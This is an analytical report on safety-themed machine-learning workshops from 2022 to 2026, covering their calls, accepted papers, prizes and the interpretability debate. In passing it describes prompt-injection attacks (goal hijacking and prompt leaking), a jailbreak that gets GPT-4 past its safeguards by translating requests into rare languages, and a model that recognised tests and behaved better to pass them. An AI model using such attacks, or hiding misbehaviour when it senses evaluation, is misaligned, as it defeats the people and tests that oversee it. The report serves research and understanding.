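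Other workshops were about whose values a system should follow. Pluralistic Alignment, at NeurIPS 2024 and ICML 2026, starts from the fact that people disagree about what they want from AI. Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment, at ICLR 2025, treated alignment as a process in which people and AI systems both adapt over time. Its topics included the effects of trying to maintain alignment across diverse populations.

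Technical governance has been a workshop topic since at least 2023. Regulatable ML, a workshop on the gaps between machine-learning research and regulation, was on the NeurIPS program in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Technical AI Governance Research, on ICML's 2026 program, is the first workshop in the table with "governance" in its title.

Biosecurity, meaning protection against the deliberate or accidental spread of dangerous organisms, does not appear in any of the 387 titles used for the table. The list omits the first San Diego day of NeurIPS 2025 and several whole meetings, so it may have missed a workshop on the subject. Many titles concern using AI to design drugs, proteins or genetic sequences. The description of one of these workshops, ICLR's 2025 workshop on biomolecular design, covers how to connect models with laboratory experiments but doesn't mention misuse.

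Some older themes appear alongside the newer ones. Interpretability was in none of the NeurIPS workshop titles in 2022, but in 2026 it is in four, and privacy is in three. NeurIPS had a workshop called Algorithmic Fairness every year from 2022 to 2024, with a different subtitle each year, but no 2026 workshop title at NeurIPS or ICML contains the word "fairness". Researchers may have moved the subject into workshops on responsible or trustworthy AI, or to conferences that specialize in it.

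Subtitles can also move a series in or out of the count when its subject has hardly changed. The fifth Robot Learning Workshop, at NeurIPS 2022, was subtitled "Trustworthy Robotics", so the broad count includes it. It excludes the sixth, seventh and eighth editions, whose subtitles refer to pretraining, human-level abilities and zero-shot performance. Compositional Learning, a series about how models combine familiar parts into new wholes, moved into the count. Its 2024 edition, at NeurIPS, was subtitled "Perspectives, Methods, and Paths Forward". The second edition, at ICML 2026, is subtitled "Safety, Interpretability, and Agents" and is one of the three workshops in ICML's narrow count.

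It is hard to tell from a title whether such a change brought in different papers or just described the same research in terms that appealed more to chairs and authors. The organizers had a reason to update the wording, since NeurIPS judges proposals partly on why the workshop is needed now.

### The announced program for NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS has accepted 48 workshops for Sydney, on 11 and 12 December, and 28 for Paris and 26 for Atlanta, on 12 and 13 December. These are the ones that count as safety-themed by title, some with their subtitles left out:

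| City | Narrow count | Added by the broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Agents in the Wild; Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems | Trustworthy AI Evaluation; Self-Evolving Diversity-Driven Search for Robust AI Systems; Interpreting Agent Behavior; Beyond Private Training; GenAI for Health; XAI4Science; Interpretability as a Science |
| Paris | PALM (personalized, aligned, long-term memory for AI systems) | Foundations of Language Model Security; Privacy in the Era of Large Opaque Models; Trustworthy AI for Good; TS-LIMITS |
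| Atlanta | Child Safety in AI | Interpretability for Discovery; Can We Trust the Judge?; Secure and Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning |

By the broad count, safety-themed workshops make up 19% of those in Sydney, 18% in Paris and 15% in Atlanta, so they are not strongly concentrated in any one city.

Several entries are doubtful. PALM is in the narrow count because of the word "aligned", but its main subject seems to be how AI systems remember information about their users. Child Safety in AI probably concerns harm to children, which many researchers would call AI ethics. Without these two, the narrow count would be two out of 102. TS-LIMITS is about predicting time series under constraints, including privacy.

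On the other hand, the rule leaves out a workshop on agents that manage other agents and one called "Who Verifies the Agents? Toward Reliable Agent Development". Both could easily attract papers on how people keep control of AI systems. The programs alone aren't enough to decide these cases, because a workshop's subject depends on its call for papers and on what people submit.

NeurIPS said in its call for proposals that Paris and Atlanta could each host 9 to 13 workshops a day, so Atlanta's 26 over two days is the maximum. Sydney had more room but also more demand, and its acceptance rate was the lowest of the three, at 21.5%.

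NeurIPS calls the list preliminary and warns that unofficial versions online are unreliable. Official titles can also change before a meeting. In 2022 the organizers of A Focus on Attention renamed it All Things Attention after the announcement, according to a tracking sheet kept by NeurIPS (2022).

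## What the Machine Learning Safety and SoLaR workshops asked for and admitted

A workshop's call for papers and accepted papers show more about its subject than its title does. Two safety-themed workshops left fairly full records. The Workshop on Machine Learning Safety met online on 9 December 2022 as part of NeurIPS. Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) met at NeurIPS in 2023 and 2024 and at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in 2025.

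The two workshops' organizers grouped safety research with different topics. The Machine Learning Safety organizers paid authors to write about existential risk (x-risk), the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. SoLaR's organizers listed safety alongside fairness and accountability. David Krueger and Samuel Bowman were involved in both workshops, giving talks at Machine Learning Safety in 2022 and helping to organize SoLaR a year later.

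### The 2022 call

Hendrycks organized the 2022 workshop with four other researchers, and they used his four headings as its topics. Their announcement gave examples of the work they wanted under every heading except robustness:

- Monitoring included interpretability, which might help people understand the goals of an advanced system. It also included anomaly detection, which had already helped researchers to catch proxy gaming, where a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Research on Trojans, another name for backdoors, belonged here too.
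- Alignment included keeping agents from pursuing unintended subgoals and making them corrigible, meaning that they do not resist correction.
- Systemic safety covered machine learning for defense against cyberattacks, for improving how people reason and for helping AI systems cooperate.

Reviewers at NeurIPS would have recognized robustness and anomaly detection at once. Far fewer of them would have met corrigibility before.

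The organizers also said that, to their knowledge, this was the first workshop at a top machine-learning conference to emphasize and explicitly discuss x-risk. Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) counts five papers on long-term safety or value alignment among the 35 accepted at the ICLR workshop Safe Machine Learning, with the rest on near-term safety. Long-term safety need not mean human extinction, so the organizers' claim may well be right, but these conferences had already included related work.

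The conference program described the workshop more cautiously than the announcement did. NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* refers to "long-term and long-tail safety risks" and safety engineering, but not to extinction or the prizes. Researchers who found the workshop through the program would have seen a meeting about reliable systems. The organizers may have thought that mentioning extinction would put off the people they wanted to attract, or they may have reused the text of their proposal.

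### Paying authors to write about existential risk

The organizers offered $100,000 in prizes. Half was for the best papers, and the other half was for papers whose authors explained how their work bears on x-risk. (Another notice of the prizes had the slightly wider wording "catastrophic or existential risks".)

To qualify, authors had to explain adequately how their work related to x-risk from AI, and their analysis had to engage with existing arguments for such risks or with strategies for reducing them, so a sentence claiming that the work would make AI safer would not have been enough. The announcement set no length or format, and it did not require authors to agree with the arguments. On a literal reading, an author who gave good reasons for thinking the risk negligible could have won.

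A few months before the deadline, Hendrycks and Mazeika published a guide to this kind of writing. *X-risk analysis for AI research* (2022) divides the analysis into three parts. The first covers ways of making systems safer today and borrows from hazard analysis, the methods engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm. The second discusses how research done now could affect the safety of future systems. The third concerns the balance between safety and general capabilities. The worry is that work meant to make models safer may also make them more powerful, and so bring dangerous systems closer.

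Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote the guide in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* because they thought the literature lacked a grounded discussion of risk and relied on half-formed hazard analysis. They concede that many people think x-risk improbable and that some estimates put its probability over the next century at a single-digit percentage, but they still think it worth getting clear about the hazards in advance.

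The announcement referred authors to a separate discussion of how the four topics bear on x-risk and did not tell them to follow the guide. But the guide gives a good idea of what one of the organizers would have wanted to read. Following the guide, applicants with a paper on anomaly detection could have argued that a detector which flags unfamiliar inputs might also flag a system that has begun to game its target. They would then have had to say whether the detector would work on much more capable systems, and whether the same technique would make those systems more capable still. This would have been difficult for researchers whose work had been measuring detection rates on photographs.

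The organizers split the prize money equally between the best research and explanations of a paper's connection with x-risk, so they valued the explanations as highly as the research. This was unusual, and it gave researchers outside the safety community a reason to read the arguments about x-risk, but also a reason to attach them to work they had already finished.

### What the 2022 workshop accepted

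NeurIPS lists 133 accepted papers, all posters. It does not give the number of submissions, so the acceptance rate is unknown. The table counts each paper once, under what seems from its title to be its main subject.

| Subject | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on models, and defenses against them | 46 | a benchmark of printed patches that mislead object detectors |
| Robustness to unusual conditions | 15 | whether image recognition changes with the computing environment |
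| Monitoring | 25 | detecting inputs unlike the training data |
| Alignment | 29 | learned reward functions that prove fragile |
| Systemic safety | 2 | evaluating the trustworthiness of anti-malware tools |
| Privacy | 6 | extracting users' text from federated learning |
| Bias and social harm | 5 | bias in face identification |
| General machine learning | 5 | how performance changes with scale |

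At least 117 of the 133 papers (88%) fit one of the four headings, so the accepted papers matched the call fairly well. Robustness (the first two rows) accounts for 61 papers, or 46%, alignment for 22%, and systemic safety for less than 2%.

Some of these classifications are debatable. Four of the alignment papers are about making decisions or learning within safety constraints and could go under robustness, which would leave alignment with 25 papers, or 19%. A paper on misleading the methods that visualize what a network has learned is counted as an attack, but it could go under monitoring because it matters mostly to people who want to use those methods for that purpose. With both changes, monitoring would have 26 papers and overtake alignment, but robustness would still come first and systemic safety last.

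The share of alignment papers was probably higher than at Safe Machine Learning in 2019, where 14% of accepted papers were on long-term safety or value alignment. The comparison is rough because the Future of Life Institute did its own sorting, and some papers, such as one on comparing reward functions, could count as either near-term or long-term.

One of the more unconventional alignment papers, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate at Oxford, argued against the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal can be expressed as maximizing a numerical reward. *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*, a newsletter published on the day of the workshop, gives one of their counterexamples, the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started. Adding up rewards along the agent's path does not capture this goal, because an ordinary reward depends on what the agent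 does and what happens to it, while the goal depends on what the agent could do, even if it never does it. The result matters for alignment because reinforcement learning specifies goals through rewards.

Most papers in the monitoring category were about unfamiliar inputs, uncertainty or finding a model's mistakes. Only a handful concerned the inner workings of networks, although the organizers had named interpretability first. One of these, *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the parts of the language model GPT-2 small that work out which person a sentence refers to.

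Systemic safety was the heading least familiar to a machine-learning conference, and only two accepted papers fit it on a strict reading. A generous reading would add two more, one on attacking malware detectors and one on alignment at the level of individuals, organizations and nations. People who study how public servants make decisions do not usually send their work to NeurIPS, and prize money probably wasn't enough to attract them.

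About a dozen of the titles refer to language models. These papers predate ChatGPT, which was released shortly before the workshop and gained over a million users in its first five days, according to *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*. The share of such titles would have been much higher a year later.

No title mentions existential risk. One contains the word "catastrophic", but it refers to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old skills when it learns new ones. Authors would normally have put an x-risk analysis in the body of the paper or an appendix, so the titles don't show how many of them wrote one. The program doesn't identify the winners of the x-risk prizes, so it is hard to judge what effect the $50,000 had.

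### The best papers

The other half of the money went to best-paper awards. The organizers gave ten, according to *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous*, an essay by AE Studio, a software consultancy that was among the winners. That is about one award for every 13 accepted papers, or $5,000 each if the organizers divided the prize equally.

AE Studio's *Ignore Previous Prompt* won in the adversarial robustness category. The paper tests two kinds of attack on language models. In goal hijacking, a user's input makes the model abandon the developer's task for a different one. In prompt leaking, the input makes the model disclose the developer's instructions. The paper concludes that simple inputs are enough, so an attacker does not need much technical skill.

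*All's Well That Ends Well* also won, according to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*. Its four authors studied side effects, the unintended changes an agent makes to its surroundings while doing its job. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly has no reason to avoid knocking over a vase. The authors penalized the agent for its impact, using specially designed distance measures, and found that this could prevent side effects while still letting the agent complete its task.

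AE Studio also names Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, among the winners. He is an author of only one accepted paper, a study of programs that beat professional-level Go AIs, so it was presumably another of the ten winners. Two of these three papers are about attacks and one is about alignment, but three out of ten is too few to show what the organizers preferred.

### What SoLaR asked for

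SoLaR's organizers limited the workshop to language models but included almost any harm the models might do. Their stated aim, in NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023), was to promote "fairness, equity, accountability, transparency, and safety". They wanted researchers to deal with risks from the early stages of development and also invited philosophers, lawyers and policy researchers to submit.

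The call for the second edition, at NeurIPS 2024, spelled this out. SoLaR's 2024 call for papers lists nine topics. Four of them are the following:

- security and privacy
- bias and exclusion
- safety, robustness and alignment
- transparency, explainability and interpretability

The others are how people develop and deploy language models, including the work of data labelers; auditing, red-teaming and evaluation; the risks of new kinds of input and output, such as images; applications for social good; and perspectives from other fields. The list gives all nine equal standing. The organizers cited a paper on universal attacks against aligned language models as an example under security, though it would fit equally well under alignment.

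The organizers had a separate track, with its own reviewers, for work on economic effects, risk assessment, regulation and the philosophy of alignment. As a rough guide, they told authors that a paper suitable for FAccT or AIES, two conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI, would suit this track. An economist could therefore expect reviewers from economics or a related field, rather than engineers looking for an experiment.

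SoLaR's organizers encouraged authors to add a statement on the social impact of their work, including its ethical aspects and future consequences. The statement resembled the x-risk analysis of 2022, but it was optional and the call offered no money for it. Authors could write about any consequence, so someone working on gender bias didn't have to discuss human extinction.

### What SoLaR accepted in 2023

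The first edition, on 16 December 2023, had 60 accepted papers, 16 of them spotlights. NeurIPS provides the abstracts, so this table classifies the papers by title and abstract, which is more reliable than using titles alone.

| Subject | Papers | Spotlights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and privacy | 11 | 4 | finding out whether a user's data helped to train a model |
| Bias and stereotypes | 10 | 1 | a dataset of subtle misogyny in film subtitles |
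| Alignment and control of models | 10 | 3 | removing harmful behavior by "unlearning" |
| Evaluating risk and reliability | 10 | 3 | testing agents safely on the open internet |
| Interpretability | 8 | 2 | locating the parts of a model involved in lying |
| Governance, accountability and data | 7 | 2 | an international consortium for risk evaluations |
| Other | 4 | 1 | whether GPT makes the same irrational choices as people |

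The SoLaR papers matched the call, and no subject dominated. Security, alignment and evaluation made up 31 papers, which is just over half, or 45% without the four on privacy. Bias and governance accounted for 17, or 28%. At Machine Learning Safety, only five of the 133 papers were about bias or social harm.

Bias papers made up a sixth of the list but received only one of the 16 spotlights. The spotlighted paper, on subtle misogyny, was also one of the workshop's two contributed orals. These numbers are too small to show that the organizers cared less about bias.

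A few of the 60 papers were about systems much more capable than those of 2023. One tested whether models know facts about their own situation, for example whether they are being tested or used, because a model that recognizes a test could behave differently during it. Only the most capable models did better than chance. Another proposed looking for contradictions in the decisions of models when those decisions are too good for people to judge. A chess engine, for instance, gave opposing valuations to equivalent boards. The proposed consortium for risk evaluations was a response to "societal-scale" risks from advanced AI. None of the 60 abstracts contains the word "existential".

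SoLaR did not exclude long-term risk, but its papers discussed it in terms of particular failures and institutions. Without a prize, contributors had little reason to write about extinction. They may also have expected an audience interested in fairness to be unsympathetic, though the program contains no evidence either way.

The best-paper talk shows what SoLaR could gain from mixing the subjects. Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated dangerous requests from English into languages that are rare in training data, and GPT-4 gave usable answers 79% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the unequal amounts of safety training data in different languages. They say this neglect used to harm mainly the people who speak those languages, but now puts every user at risk because anyone can get around the safeguards with a free translation tool. The paper is hard to classify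 as either fairness or safety research, and SoLaR did not require the researchers to choose.

*Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning* also belonged to both subjects. Developers train chatbots on the preferences of people with different values. The paper proved that the standard method combines these preferences as if by Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for the alternatives it beats. The rule ignores how strongly people feel, so an answer that most people slightly prefer can outscore one that matters a great deal to a minority. It also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Whose preferences a model should learn is a question of fairness, and the training method the paper examines is the main one in practical alignment.

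The 2022 list also contained a little work of this sort. For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, Rismani and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people in industry about how they manage social and ethical risks, and asked for their first reactions to two methods that safety engineers use to find out how a system could fail. The paper concludes that the methods could help but would be hard to fit into the fast pace of machine-learning companies. In *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks*, Jatho and colleagues (2022) applied one of these methods to the prescription drug databases that many US states maintain, several of which use a risk score derived by machine learning. Both papers would have fit SoLaR's call at least as well as the call they were submitted to.

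### The later editions and the move to COLM

SoLaR met again at NeurIPS on 14 December 2024, with talks on interpretability, law, the robustness of language models, culture, and trials run inside the UK government. Its panel included Yoshua Bengio, who has often warned of catastrophic risk from AI, and Margaret Mitchell, best known for her work on AI ethics. The workshop's site links to a list of accepted papers but gives no total and lists no awards, so it is hard to tell whether the mix changed after 2023.

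The third SoLaR workshop took place in Montreal on 10 October 2025, at COLM, a conference on language models. SoLaR (2025) doesn't give a reason for the move from NeurIPS, or any totals or awards. The obvious explanation is the shared subject. Competition could also have played a part, since NeurIPS had turned down strong workshop proposals on language models the year before. There is no public record of whether SoLaR's organizers applied to NeurIPS for 2025.

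The organizers kept the same nine topics, and the 2025 speakers covered a similar range. Yulia Tsvetkov spoke on the ethics and safety of language-model agents in health care, and the title of David Duvenaud's talk referred to power-seeking by institutions and states after human-level AI arrives. The organizers changed how they divided the two tracks, so that the sociotechnical track also took philosophy, law, policy and empirical studies outside the usual methods of machine learning, such as research with human participants.

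SoLaR was in the broad count of NeurIPS safety workshops in 2023 and 2024, so its move lowered that count by one even though the workshop still existed. It also kept a connection with the main tracks, as its 2025 call for papers let authors submit work they had also sent to COLM or NeurIPS 2025.

### Light review and broad calls

A skeptic could object that workshops like these admit weak papers, and papers on other subjects relabelled as safety research. If so, a long list of accepted papers would mainly reflect researchers' desire to publish.

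The way the workshops chose papers gives this some support. SoLaR's 2024 organizers promised at least two reviewers for each paper, one fewer than NeurIPS now asks workshops to aim for, and returned decisions 25 days after the deadline. Papers were limited to five pages, excluding references and appendices. Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini, two of the five organizers of the 2022 Machine Learning Safety workshop, each co-authored a paper on its list, and Alan Chan, one of SoLaR's twelve organizers, co-authored three of the 60 papers on its 2023 list. This is common at workshops, and the organizers may have left the decisions on their own papers to others, but the programs include no explanation of how those decisions were made.

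A few accepted papers also seem far from their workshop's subject. The 2022 list includes one on estimating the effects of treatments and another on a puzzle in Bayesian statistics, and SoLaR accepted one on helping models answer questions about images through an "inner monologue". These papers may have a connection to the subject that their titles and abstracts leave out. The Bayesian paper, for example, could bear on how well a model judges its own uncertainty. Only about nine of the 193 papers on the two lists seem this distant, too few to discredit either workshop.

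Relabelling is a more serious worry at the 2022 workshop because 46 of its papers were on attacks and defenses. Researchers had been publishing on that subject for years, and many of these papers would surely have existed without the workshop. The organizers' definition of safety included them, so nobody had to disguise their work. Whether these papers help with the risks that motivated the workshop depends on how far robustness research carries over to alignment. Participants at Safe Machine Learning discussed this in 2019, according to the Future of Life Institute. One argument for a connection was that a system that games its reward has in effect found an adversarial example, an input that fools the reward function. The discussion also included a warning that near-term solutions may not be general enough to help with value alignment. For readers persuaded by that warning, the 29 alignment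 papers are a better measure of what the workshop drew than all 133.

The organizers explained why their calls were broad. The organizers of the 2022 Machine Learning Safety workshop wanted to bring together researchers from different machine-learning communities, because they thought that long-term and rare risks will matter more as the technology spreads and that researchers should deal with them in advance. A narrow call would mostly have attracted people who already agreed. SoLaR's organizers said they listed many topics because language models have wide-ranging impacts, and they wanted the workshop to start a conversation between disciplines. They did not directly defend their light review, but they explicitly welcomed works in progress, which would rarely be accepted to the main track.

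Several of SoLaR's 2023 abstracts describe their findings as preliminary or tentative. One of these papers, *Social Contract AI*, received one of the workshop's two orals. It tested whether an AI assistant can infer a group's norms from its behavior in a simple bargaining game. The assistant learned standard strategies accurately but generalized poorly when players bargained over something not seen in training, such as grams of medicine. A main-track reviewer might have asked the authors to solve that problem first, but at a workshop they could report it and get advice.

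Light review may also make it easier to publish negative results. One paper at the 2022 workshop reported that debate did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In debate, people or AI systems argue for opposing answers so that a human judge can pick the right one. Some alignment researchers hope to use it to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors, so it is useful for other groups to learn about such a failure before they build on the idea.

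The drawback is that acceptance is weak evidence of quality, and outsiders may not realize this. AE Studio opens its essay by saying that it "recently won a fancy award at a highfalutin' ML conference (NeurIPS 2022)", and mentions only two paragraphs later that the paper was submitted to a workshop. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would think the paper had won a prize from the main conference, which had not reviewed it.

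## The mechanistic interpretability workshops, 2024 to 2026

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behavior from its internal computations. They held workshops at ICML in 2024, NeurIPS in 2025 and ICML in 2026. The broad count of safety-themed workshops includes all three only because it covers interpretability. Safety researchers look inside models because a model's answers may not reveal its goals. The organizers also invited people who study these networks out of scientific curiosity or to make them work better.

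### Size, dates and prizes

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped organize the first two workshops, described the 2024 one as the first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability. He called the workshop a "lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy.

The 2024 figures below come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's site. Most of the others come from the organizers' emails, including the one that opened the 2025 call (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025) and *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026). A dash means the evidence is missing.

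| | ICML 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place and date | Vienna, 27 July | San Diego, 7 December | Seoul, 10 or 11 July |
| Page limits | 4 (short) or 8 (long) | 4 (short) or 9 (long) | – |
| Submission deadline | 29 May | 22 August | 8 May |
| Decisions | 23 June | – | 12 June |
| Accepted papers | 93 | – | – |
| Attendance | – | over 600 | – |
| Awards | three cash prizes, two honorable mentions | spotlights | – |

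The 2024 workshop had 93 papers, more than the 60 at SoLaR's first edition but fewer than the 133 at Machine Learning Safety. Its site does not list the number of submissions, so it gives little indication of how selective the reviewers were. They had 25 days, the same as SoLaR's reviewers that year.

The 2025 attendance figure comes from *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal to ICML's workshop chairs for the 2026 edition. They had an incentive to mention high attendance, but the number is plausible for a popular subject at NeurIPS. It doesn't show why people came. In 2024, anyone registered for ICML's workshops could attend, and the organizers expressly welcomed people with no research experience.

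The organizers paid out $1,750 in 2024, in prizes of $1,000, $500 and $250. That is less than 2% of what the Machine Learning Safety organizers offered in 2022, and papers did not have to discuss risk to win. The first prize went to *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. The second went to *InversionView*, by Xinting Huang and three colleagues, which presents a method for reading information out of a network's activity (Saarland University, *Top Paper Prize at the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, 2024).

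Judging by their titles, the other three honored papers were about whether the field's methods work. One proposed statistical tests for circuits, one warned about a common way of establishing causes inside a network, and one used board games to measure progress with a popular technique. None of the five titles mentions a safety problem. *Mechinterp Spotlight* (2025), a note by a spotlighted author, shows that the organizers had chosen that year's spotlight papers within a month of the deadline.

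### The 2024 call

The 2024 organizers defined their subject as reverse engineering networks to find the algorithms they have learned and describe them in terms people can understand. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small group of components that together produce one behavior. The organizers' example was *Interpretability in the Wild*, the study of GPT-2 small that the Machine Learning Safety workshop had accepted in 2022.

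The organizers asked for six kinds of work: new techniques, exploratory study of parts of a network, work on superposition, applications, ways to reduce the human labor involved, and basic science. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers were trying to separate these features with sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that re-express a model's activity as a combination of a few features, each ideally with one meaning.

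Of the six, only applications was closely related to safety. The organizers suggested studying jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and hallucinations, and asked where mechanistic interpretability does better than simpler methods.

They pressed this last question quite hard, even though they were promoting the field. They acknowledged the criticism that researchers demonstrate their methods on cherry-picked toy tasks, and they wanted to see mechanistic interpretability win a "fair fight" on a real problem, such as making a model flatter its users less. It would have to beat strong methods that do not require understanding the mechanism, such as further training. They also warned of illusions, which are convincing but false explanations. Much of the later dispute between pragmatic and ambitious researchers concerns the same question.

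### How the scope widened

In July 2025 Nanda, writing for the organizing committee, invited any paper that advances "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". This is a looser test than requiring reverse engineering. For example, a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, may work well at detecting when the model is lying without anyone knowing how the model produces the lie. In 2024 the organizers had mentioned linear probes as a baseline that mechanistic methods should beat. Under the 2025 wording, a good paper about the probe itself would probably qualify.

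However, the change was smaller than it looks. Nanda's 2024 announcement had already welcomed work that was not "traditional" mechanistic interpretability if it furthered a principled understanding of models, and the 2024 call ended its list of topics with anything else that authors could convincingly defend. The organizers had also invited negative results, software, datasets, tutorials, clear explanations of difficult ideas, and position pieces. In an email a few weeks before the 2025 deadline, they described their view of what furthers the field as "expansive" (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025) then largely repeated the 2024 list under the heading "Expanded Scope", with rigorous replications and critiques as the main additions.

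For 2026 the organizers invited work on all aspects of the subject, including methods, tools, applications, evaluations and theory. In 2024 they had allowed work still under review but refused papers already accepted by a peer-reviewed conference. In 2026 they welcomed papers already accepted by ICML's main track. The 2026 list of papers will therefore be a poorer guide than the 2024 list to what a workshop adds, since some of its papers had already passed main-track review.

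### What counts as a contribution

The 2024 workshop invited rigorous negative results, and the 2025 workshop explicitly asked for replications and critiques. A four-page paper showing that a published result about a circuit holds only for the original prompts would have fit either call. NeurIPS reviewers grade main-track papers partly on originality and significance, and some would have asked what was new. NeurIPS has since made negative results a contribution type, so the difference is smaller in 2026.

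Other contributions on the organizers' lists would have a harder time in a main track because they contain no new findings. These include coding tutorials and what the organizers call distillations, which are clear explanations of ideas that other people have already published. The 2024 organizers wanted such work because they thought introductory material and easy-to-use software had contributed a great deal to the field's rapid growth by letting newcomers start research quickly.

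The 2024 review criteria fit these invitations badly. Reviewers were to judge originality and novelty, technical strength, and relevance to the workshop. A distillation is unoriginal by design, so a reviewer who applied the criteria strictly would have to mark it down, and the call did not say how to treat such a case. A reader who started the thread *Would a tooling paper be appropriate for this workshop?* under the 2024 announcement got more useful advice, which was to write the paper so that other researchers in the field would want to use the tool, for example by showing previously hard tasks that it made easy.

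In 2025 the organizers added two requirements. They would accept inconclusive papers that clearly described the strengths and weaknesses of the work, but reject any that played down or left out a significant limitation. Reviewers would also consider whether others could reproduce the results. The rule on limitations is stricter than the usual description of workshops as places for unfinished work would suggest. But the organizers' emails do not show how often reviewers rejected a paper on either ground, and reviewers are unlikely to notice a well-hidden limitation.

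Short papers can also leave evidence unreviewed. In 2024 authors could add unlimited appendices, but reviewers did not have to read them. Evidence for a claim about a network often consists of many small experiments, and a four-page paper would have to put most of these in the appendices.

### The pragmatic position

Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the 2026 program to encourage debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches. Advocates of each approach had published their case in December 2025, the month of the NeurIPS workshop.

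In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) report that they no longer aim to reverse engineer networks completely. They now choose problems by how much a solution would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, go well. To avoid fooling themselves, they measure progress on a proxy task, a concrete problem with a measurable outcome. A good proxy task is one where success would convince them that they had moved closer to the larger goal.

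Their main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but it had become better at noticing that it was being tested, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's interpretability researchers identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted the pattern while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The researchers did not need a full account of how the model works to correct the misleading result, though 8% may be an underestimate because they only partly removed the awareness.

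The team's other evidence is its own disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which it studied for much of 2024. The researchers got the autoencoders to reproduce a model's activity more accurately while using few features, but they could not tell what this improvement implied about understanding the model. They learned more from trying to use the features. They had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this mostly proved false. Attempts to make models forget selected knowledge also went poorly.

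Nanda and colleagues concede that ambitious work might succeed with more time and money, and they do not claim that it is useless or should stop. They ask more researchers who share their goals to work pragmatically. They say that what they now propose is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and that they do not much care what people call it.

### The ambitious position

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI's interpretability team defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work, speaking for himself rather than the team. He gives two reasons. First, understanding the mechanism helps researchers tell apart explanations that predict the same outward behavior, such as whether a model is scheming or merely mistaken. Gao compares this to using a proper debugger instead of printing a few values and guessing from them. Second, he thinks AGI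 will probably be very different from current models, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

Gao answers the criticism that "full understanding" is too vague to measure by pointing to demanding tests that nobody has come near to passing. Researchers can test an explanation of a feature by replacing the feature's real activity with what the explanation predicts and checking whether the model performs as well as before. They can test a circuit by disabling everything outside it. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests that Gao and his colleagues can devise, so researchers have to use weaker tests for now.

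As evidence of progress, Gao compares the team's results with the 2022 paper *Interpretability in the Wild*. The circuit in that paper contains over two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words, and each head has 64 channels. Gao's team can explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they trained new models to have simple circuits, whereas the 2022 paper explained an existing model. Gao admits that this makes the two hard to compare, and guesses that the technique could be extended to existing models.

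One commenter on Gao's essay thinks the goal is unattainable because no person can hold all the detail in a large model. Even answering one question perfectly would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that changes the answer. The commenter also asks how ambitious research would differ from pragmatic research if it settled for good approximations. This is a strong objection to the word "fully", but much of Gao's second argument still holds, and the commenter agrees that many ambitious projects are more likely to remain useful for future systems.

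Another commenter describes a weakness of pragmatic methods. If developers use a signal from inside a model to decide which models to keep, they will tend to keep models whose faults do not show up in that signal. In the Sonnet example, a later model might recognize tests without showing the pattern that Anthropic's researchers subtracted. A better understanding of the mechanism might reveal this, though nobody has shown that it would.

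The two sides are closer than their labels suggest, since Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible and Nanda's team accepts that it may be possible. They disagree mostly about whether there is time to wait for it and how researchers should judge their progress until then. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, an essay written partly in reply to both, argues that each side is right about something important but also misses something.

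The dispute affects which papers workshop reviewers favor. A pragmatic reviewer might admire a method that suppresses a dangerous behavior in a commercial model even if nobody understands why it works, while an ambitious one might prefer a complete explanation of a model too small to be useful. The looser wording of 2025 made room for the first kind of paper without excluding the second. According to the summary of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team was changing direction that year. This may have influenced the wording, but he was one of twelve organizers, and they gave no reason for it in their emails.

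### Whether a workshop on interpretability is a safety workshop

The word "safety" does not appear on the 2024 workshop's site. The organizers motivated the subject by pointing out that people use models in high-stakes situations without knowing how they work, which makes it hard to rely on them or to deal with undesirable behavior. Safety researchers would share this concern, but so would a hospital buying diagnostic software. The July 2025 call and the August reminder don't mention safety either.

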